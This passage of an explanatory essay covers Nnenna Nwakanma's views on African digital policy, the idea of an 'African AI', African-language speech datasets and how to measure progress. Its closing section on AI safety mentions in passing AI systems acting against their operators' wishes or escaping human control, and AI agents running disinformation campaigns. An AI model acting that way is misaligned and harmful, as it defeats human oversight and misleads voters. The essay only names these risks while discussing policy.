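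Ndung'u supported Nwakanma's proposal, and her general answer to such risks was that designers must build security, data protection and inclusion into a system from the start. Good design can let a doctor see medical records but not school ones, show cardholders who has looked at their data, and keep a paper alternative. But a later government can change the design or order officials to ignore it. Someone outside the government has to be able to stop that, and CIPESA warns that Kenya's draft AI guidance leaves government and security agencies without meaningful oversight. Public pressure can help. In BMZ Digital's *Data colonialism, digital rights*, the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola recalls that civil society challenged a European company's work on Kenya's digital systems and helped bring about stronger data protection.

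Nwakanma's proposal goes much further than her example requires. A doctor in Nigeria treating a visitor from Ghana needs to know about allergies, medicines and past illnesses, but not the patient's driving licence or school reports. A short medical summary that patients carry on a phone or card, and show when they choose, would provide most of the benefit without linking the rest of their records.

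## Skills, languages and the idea of an African AI

Nwakanma said three things would make the African Digital Compact a success: a digital identity, an internet connection anywhere on the continent, and the skills to earn a living with that connection. According to the Digital Watch transcript of the 2025 webinar, she wants a future in which "we don't just download off other people, we also upload". Africans would get paid and create, as well as pay and consume.

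She was talking about the internet and data, not AI, and she had held the view for years. In *Creating a Free & Open Internet for All*, an interview on the podcast So This Is My Why during the Covid pandemic, she said everyone should be able to contribute to the Web and "co-create" it as well as use it. She started by drawing dresses on a computer and taking the printouts to tailors who had kept misunderstanding her descriptions. She also taught email to her father, who wrote letters for his village, and he then taught his neighbours.

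### What it takes to produce

The first requirement is an internet connection. Nwakanma said fibre in Lagos does nothing for her once she is back in her village, and she hoped that in ten years she would not have to leave her compound to look for a 4G signal. She also wants a reasonable price. Yedaly said the African Union's target is for everyone to have at least two megabits per second, on a device that costs no more than $50. That speed is enough to use a chatbot, but slow for making videos or working with large datasets. He added that nothing digital can happen without electricity.

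She said less about how people would acquire the skills. In *Nnenna Nwakanma*, an earlier Gal Talks Tech interview about women in technology, she recommended keeping girls in school until they finish and giving women entrepreneurs access to capital. Capital matters for her argument because producers usually have to spend money before they earn any.

People also need a way to get paid, or many will not upload anything. At a 2024 session on African knowledge and AI, DiploFoundation's director, Jovan Kurbalija, cited a study that found people from Africa had written only 5% of Wikipedia's material about the continent. According to Digital Watch's *How African knowledge and wisdom can inspire the development and governance* (2024), Yedaly said African experts had once told him they did not contribute because their knowledge was all they had to sell. AI developers commonly train their systems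 on Wikipedia, so a system may learn about Africa largely from outsiders.

But uploading and getting paid are not enough either. Kate Kallot, founder of the data company Amini, complained in a July 2025 speech that trained programmers from Kenya to the Philippines end up labelling data for other people's AI systems (Digital Watch's *AI in Africa* (2025)). Data labellers upload their work and get paid for it, but they normally have no say in what the finished system does and no share in its profits. Nwakanma presumably wants Africans to own some of what they produce, although she did not say so about AI.

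### The Kigali keynote

Two years before the webinar, Nwakanma gave a keynote to people already producing AI in Africa, at the Africa AI Conference in Kigali on 12–14 June 2023. About 150 researchers, practitioners and policymakers attended, according to CSEA, an African economics institute that sent its research director. She spoke about why people build AI and how to build it responsibly. *Advancing Openness and Responsibility* (2023), by AI4D, a programme that supports AI research in Africa, adds that she called for self-reliance, accountability and responsible leadership.

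The account quotes her directly only once. She told the audience not to forget the Africans who came before them, because "we are standing on the shoulders of those who fought for open AI". She almost certainly meant openness in AI, not the company OpenAI, given her background in free software. The rest paraphrases her too briefly to show what she thought responsible AI required in practice.

Her call for self-reliance was a little awkward because the conference's organisers included a Canadian and a German development agency. Many African AI researchers depend on money from such agencies. The conference could hardly have been held without it, but this funding gives the agencies some influence over which projects go ahead.

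Asking why people build AI, as Nwakanma does, can also lead to the conclusion that they should not. Chinasa Okolo, a Nigerian-American specialist in AI policy, warns governments in *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025) against treating AI as a cure for the continent's problems. Okolo later said that hospitals, teachers' pay and a reliable electricity grid would solve many of them better than AI.

### "No thing called an African AI"

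Near the end of the webinar, Getao passed on a participant's question about having an African artificial intelligence. Nwakanma replied that "there is no thing called an African internet or an African AI". She said Africans could instead talk about "this technology for us, for our own problems".

"African AI" can mean at least four things, and a system can fit one meaning without fitting the others.

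| Meaning | Example | Nwakanma's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI made in Africa | Amini, which began in Africa, helps farmers in Nepal build datasets about spices | Probably in favour, since she wants Africans to create technology |
| AI trained on African data and languages | A foreign company trains a speech system on recordings from Ghana | No stated view, though she wants African countries to share health data |
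| AI under African control | A ministry runs an American or Chinese model on its own servers | No stated view on AI, though she wants Africans to have more power over their data |
| AI used for African problems | A Kenyan asks ChatGPT for personal advice | Explicitly in favour |

She seems to reject a fifth idea, that Africans need a different kind of technology from everyone else. She began her answer by saying that Africans are human beings like any other. Her view also makes sense for someone who has spent her career on the internet, which is useful because it is one network. A truly separate "African internet" would cut Africans off from that network.

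The comparison with AI is weaker because many AI models can exist side by side, and training one in Nairobi doesn't cut anyone off from the others. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, wants African countries to train models together. He argued in February 2026 that without an alternative, perhaps built from open-source models, Africans have no choice but to use the big American and Chinese systems. Nwakanma gave no reason to oppose such a joint effort.

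Other Africans do claim a distinctive approach to AI. The African Observatory on Responsible AI refers to "Africa's unique approach to AI development" in its *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue*. At the 2024 session, the Gambian ambassador Muhammadou Kah wanted developers to build into their systems Ubuntu, the philosophy that people are who they are through their relations with others. He thought this would lead to technology that strengthens communities. Nwakanma also praised "the spirit of ubuntu", a few minutes after denying that there was an African AI. If Africans have their own way of doing things, as she believes, someone could design a system around it. She may have thought that such a system would still be AI and wouldn't need a continental label.

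Her denial is compatible with her call for African unity, which concerns people and governments. Africans could move freely, recognise one another's documents and share computers while using the same kinds of AI as everyone else. A single African AI would also be hard to define. In the Web Foundation's *Nnenna Nwakanma on the Web in Africa* (2015), she said that summing up online freedom across the continent in one sentence was a real challenge, because Africa "is not a country" and has 54 countries and more than 2,000 living languages. She would probably not object to some uses of the label. At the IGF session *African AI* (2023), a speaker proposed sharing data and models openly as a foundation for local innovation, which is close to what she wanted from free software.

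The weakness of her answer is that a system can be available for African problems and still handle them badly. Kurbalija told the 2024 session about a former student in Nairobi who had cheated on his wife and asked ChatGPT how to save the marriage. It recommended counselling. He thought his wife would refuse, so he confessed to her brother instead, the family stepped in, and the couple are still married. This is a single second-hand anecdote, counselling is not foolish advice, and a fuller prompt might have produced a better answer. But the story shows why the second meaning matters to the fourth, because a system trained on little African material is less likely to suggest talking to the wife's brother.

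### African languages

Nwakanma has made no known public statement about AI in African languages. In the webinar, Ndung'u raised language barriers. She said they complicate trade and public services, and that the African Digital Compact proposes to overcome them with AI and local content. Ndung'u's figure of "over 200 languages" is far too low, as Nwakanma's figure from 2015 shows.

Nwakanma came closest to the subject when she praised WhatsApp. She said that even "our mothers and our brothers" who cannot read or write can now leave voice notes. Voice notes are a good example of technology that includes people without first requiring them to change. They also work in every language, because WhatsApp only has to carry the sound to someone who understands it. An AI assistant has to recognise the words itself, so it may be useless to a woman who has sent voice notes in Maasai for years.

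Developers have had little data to train such assistants on. Africa has a third of the world's languages, but less than 0.1% of its websites are in local ones, according to CADE's *Rethinking Multilingualism in the Digital Age*. In *African languages for AI*, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025) blame decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government. Many African languages also lack keyboards, spell-checkers or agreed spellings, which makes datasets more expensive to build.

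The three researchers work on African Next Voices, which they describe as probably the largest dataset of African languages for AI so far. It is mainly for training software that turns speech into text. Teams recorded people reading aloud and talking freely about everyday life, health, money and farming. In Kenya, speakers described pictures in their own language so the recordings would contain natural speech. The researchers say everyone gave informed consent and received fair pay.

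TRT Afrika's *Ogbonge hope dey for African languages on top AI mata*, an article in Nigerian Pidgin, gives the total as 9,000 hours in 18 languages. Marivate and his colleagues name only 17:

- five in Kenya: Dholuo, Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali
- five through the Nigerian team: Bambara, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba
- seven in South Africa: isiNdebele, isiXhosa, isiZulu, Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana and Tshivenda

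The project averages 500 hours per language on the first count and about 530 on the second. Either way, it covers less than 1% of the continent's languages, but several of those, such as Hausa and Yoruba, have tens of millions of speakers, so it could help more people than that percentage suggests. Small languages will be harder, since recording them costs about as much per hour but benefits far fewer people. Although the project is African-run, it relied on American funders, mainly the Gates Foundation, with some money from Meta.

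Chenai Chair, who once worked at Nwakanma's Web Foundation and now leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, is wary of the sudden interest in AI for African languages. In Chair (2026), *Linguistic Diversity*, she recalls that before the pandemic people laughed her and her colleagues out of rooms for discussing it, because the continent still had "a digital access issue". Now companies see new markets in Africa. She advises people to "follow the money" and to ask whether those who supply the recordings will also build the products.

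Nwakanma, too, puts connection first. If AI becomes a common way to use the internet, that order will make less sense than it did when people went online mostly to read pages and message each other. Someone could have a good signal and still be unable to use much of what is online.

Chair has also come across communities that did not want their language digitised. Younger people may want to record the language to stay close to their families, while their elders refuse because it is personal or because keeping it private protects them. Chair thinks such a refusal should stand, but admits that she doesn't know who owns a language.

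Individual consent, which African Next Voices obtained, does not settle this, because once enough people have agreed to be recorded, software can process the speech of everyone who speaks the language, including those who refused. Chair warns that governments and companies could then use it for surveillance. For example, software that transcribes a Dholuo-speaking farmer's question could also transcribe an activist's phone calls.

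### Measuring success

In her closing remarks at the webinar, Nwakanma proposed that Africa measure success differently from the West. She imagined two runners. One starts at 50 metres and reaches 100, and everyone applauds. The other starts at zero and reaches 60, finishing 40 metres behind the first but having run 10 metres farther.

The first runner ranks higher by level, but the second ranks higher by progress. Progress is the better measure of effort, or of how well a government has done with what it inherited. It also shows where things are heading. The gap between the runners has shrunk from 50 metres to 40, so if both kept up their pace, the second would draw level after four more rounds.

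African internet access fits her example fairly well. It rose by about 35 percentage points in twenty years, according to Mactar Seck's figures, whereas a country that began at 70% could have gained at most 30. Ranking by progress therefore favours late starters when a measure has a ceiling.

Computing capacity has no such ceiling, so countries that are already ahead can also add more of it than the others. Suppose one country triples its capacity from 1 unit to 3, while another goes from 100 to 150. The first has grown much faster in percentage terms, but it has added 2 units and the second has added 50. The second has therefore done better by Nwakanma's own test, which is distance covered.

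Kallot said in July 2025 that Africa had 19% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. That is at most about a twentieth of the world average per person. Koné put Africa's share of the world's data centres at almost 2%, so if both figures are right, African centres are also smaller on average than those elsewhere.

Influence over AI depends heavily on the resources a country or company already has. A laboratory can train a large model only with the computers it has, however quickly it acquired them. Thigo similarly said that African governments with small economies have to bargain with companies worth trillions of dollars. Paul Kagame has warned that AI is concentrated in a few countries and that Africa must not be "once again playing catch-up" (Kagame).

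Kallot rejects the question of catching up. She thinks Africans will do better by focusing on small, efficient models suited to local conditions than by chasing the largest ones, and Marivate and his colleagues also give priority to small models. This could work for speech recognition or crop disease, but it would give African countries less say over the most powerful systems, which others would still build. Sharing computing power would help somewhat. In February 2026, Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, announced an African Compute Initiative to give university researchers across the continent access to advanced chips.

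Payments are Nwakanma's best evidence that countries that start late can still reach a high level. M-Pesa, which began in Kenya in 2007, lets people send money by phone without a bank account, and she said she had since seen Americans start to adopt mobile money. In Nigeria, she said, a bank transfer reaches the other person's account within five seconds. Both are successes in absolute terms as well as in the progress they represent. Kenya's shortage of banks even helped, because M-Pesa met a need that people in richer countries did not have. A shortage of computers is harder to get around for developers who want to train a large AI model.

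She also wanted to measure dignity, since the West measures success "in dollars and euros". In the podcast she had made happiness her measure of a successful person. She did not explain how to measure dignity, but her examples suggest counting how long a citizen waits for a passport or how much personal information an office demands. Extending her argument to AI, one could count how many people can use a public service in their own language, or can get a person to reconsider a machine's decision. A government that chose its own indicators could pick the ones on which it already does well.

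### Her answer on AI safety

Getao had also relayed a question about AI safety. Nwakanma, saying she would be brief, answered that the Africa she wants will not "go and bomb other countries" and that Africans seek the well-being of their own people. She did not name any technical risk, such as a system that gives dangerous advice or acts against its operators' wishes.

Her answer concerns what people intend to do with AI, and doesn't address the harm it can do despite good intentions, as when a well-meaning hospital installs a system that misreads X-rays. It would be unfair to conclude that she had no view of such risks, because she had only a few minutes for two questions and her closing remarks, and that same week she helped draft the Vatican appeal, which calls for holding back superintelligence.

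Speakers at a roundtable on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in India, were more specific. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) records that Thigo's main worries were dependence on foreign systems, the extraction of African data, and AI built without African knowledge. Shock was most concerned about disinformation around elections in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, much of it aimed at women in politics, and pointed out that one person can now design an AI agent to run a whole campaign. In the podcast, Nwakanma had treated reducing misinformation as every web user's responsibility, but individual responsibility is a weak defence against someone who can produce falsehoods at that scale.

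Thigo also wanted to redefine "existential risk" for Africa. The term usually refers to threats to humanity's survival, including AI that escapes human control. He thought a few scientists should study that, but put the chance of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa at "nil" and gave priority to threats to democracy and social harmony. He is right that those harms are already happening, and African governments have few specialists to spare. But if developers in California or Beijing lost control of a powerful system, Africans would be at risk too, and they would have had less say in preventing it.

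Thigo's first worry is close to Nwakanma's wish for Africans to produce as well as consume. Considering well-being and dignity can also help identify harms that a purely technical test would miss. Okolo told the roundtable about universities in Nigeria and South Africa where AI graded exams and students had trouble contesting their marks. Even if the marks were accurate, a student who cannot get anyone to review them has a complaint about dignity.

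Few people outside those universities heard about such cases. When Okolo searched databases of AI incidents for "Africa", they redirected her to results about African Americans. She wants a proper record of harms on the continent, so that governments know what to regulate and whom to hold responsible. Many people affected may not know that AI was involved. At the roundtable, Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance presented a national survey in which nearly 75% of South Africans knew very little about AI.
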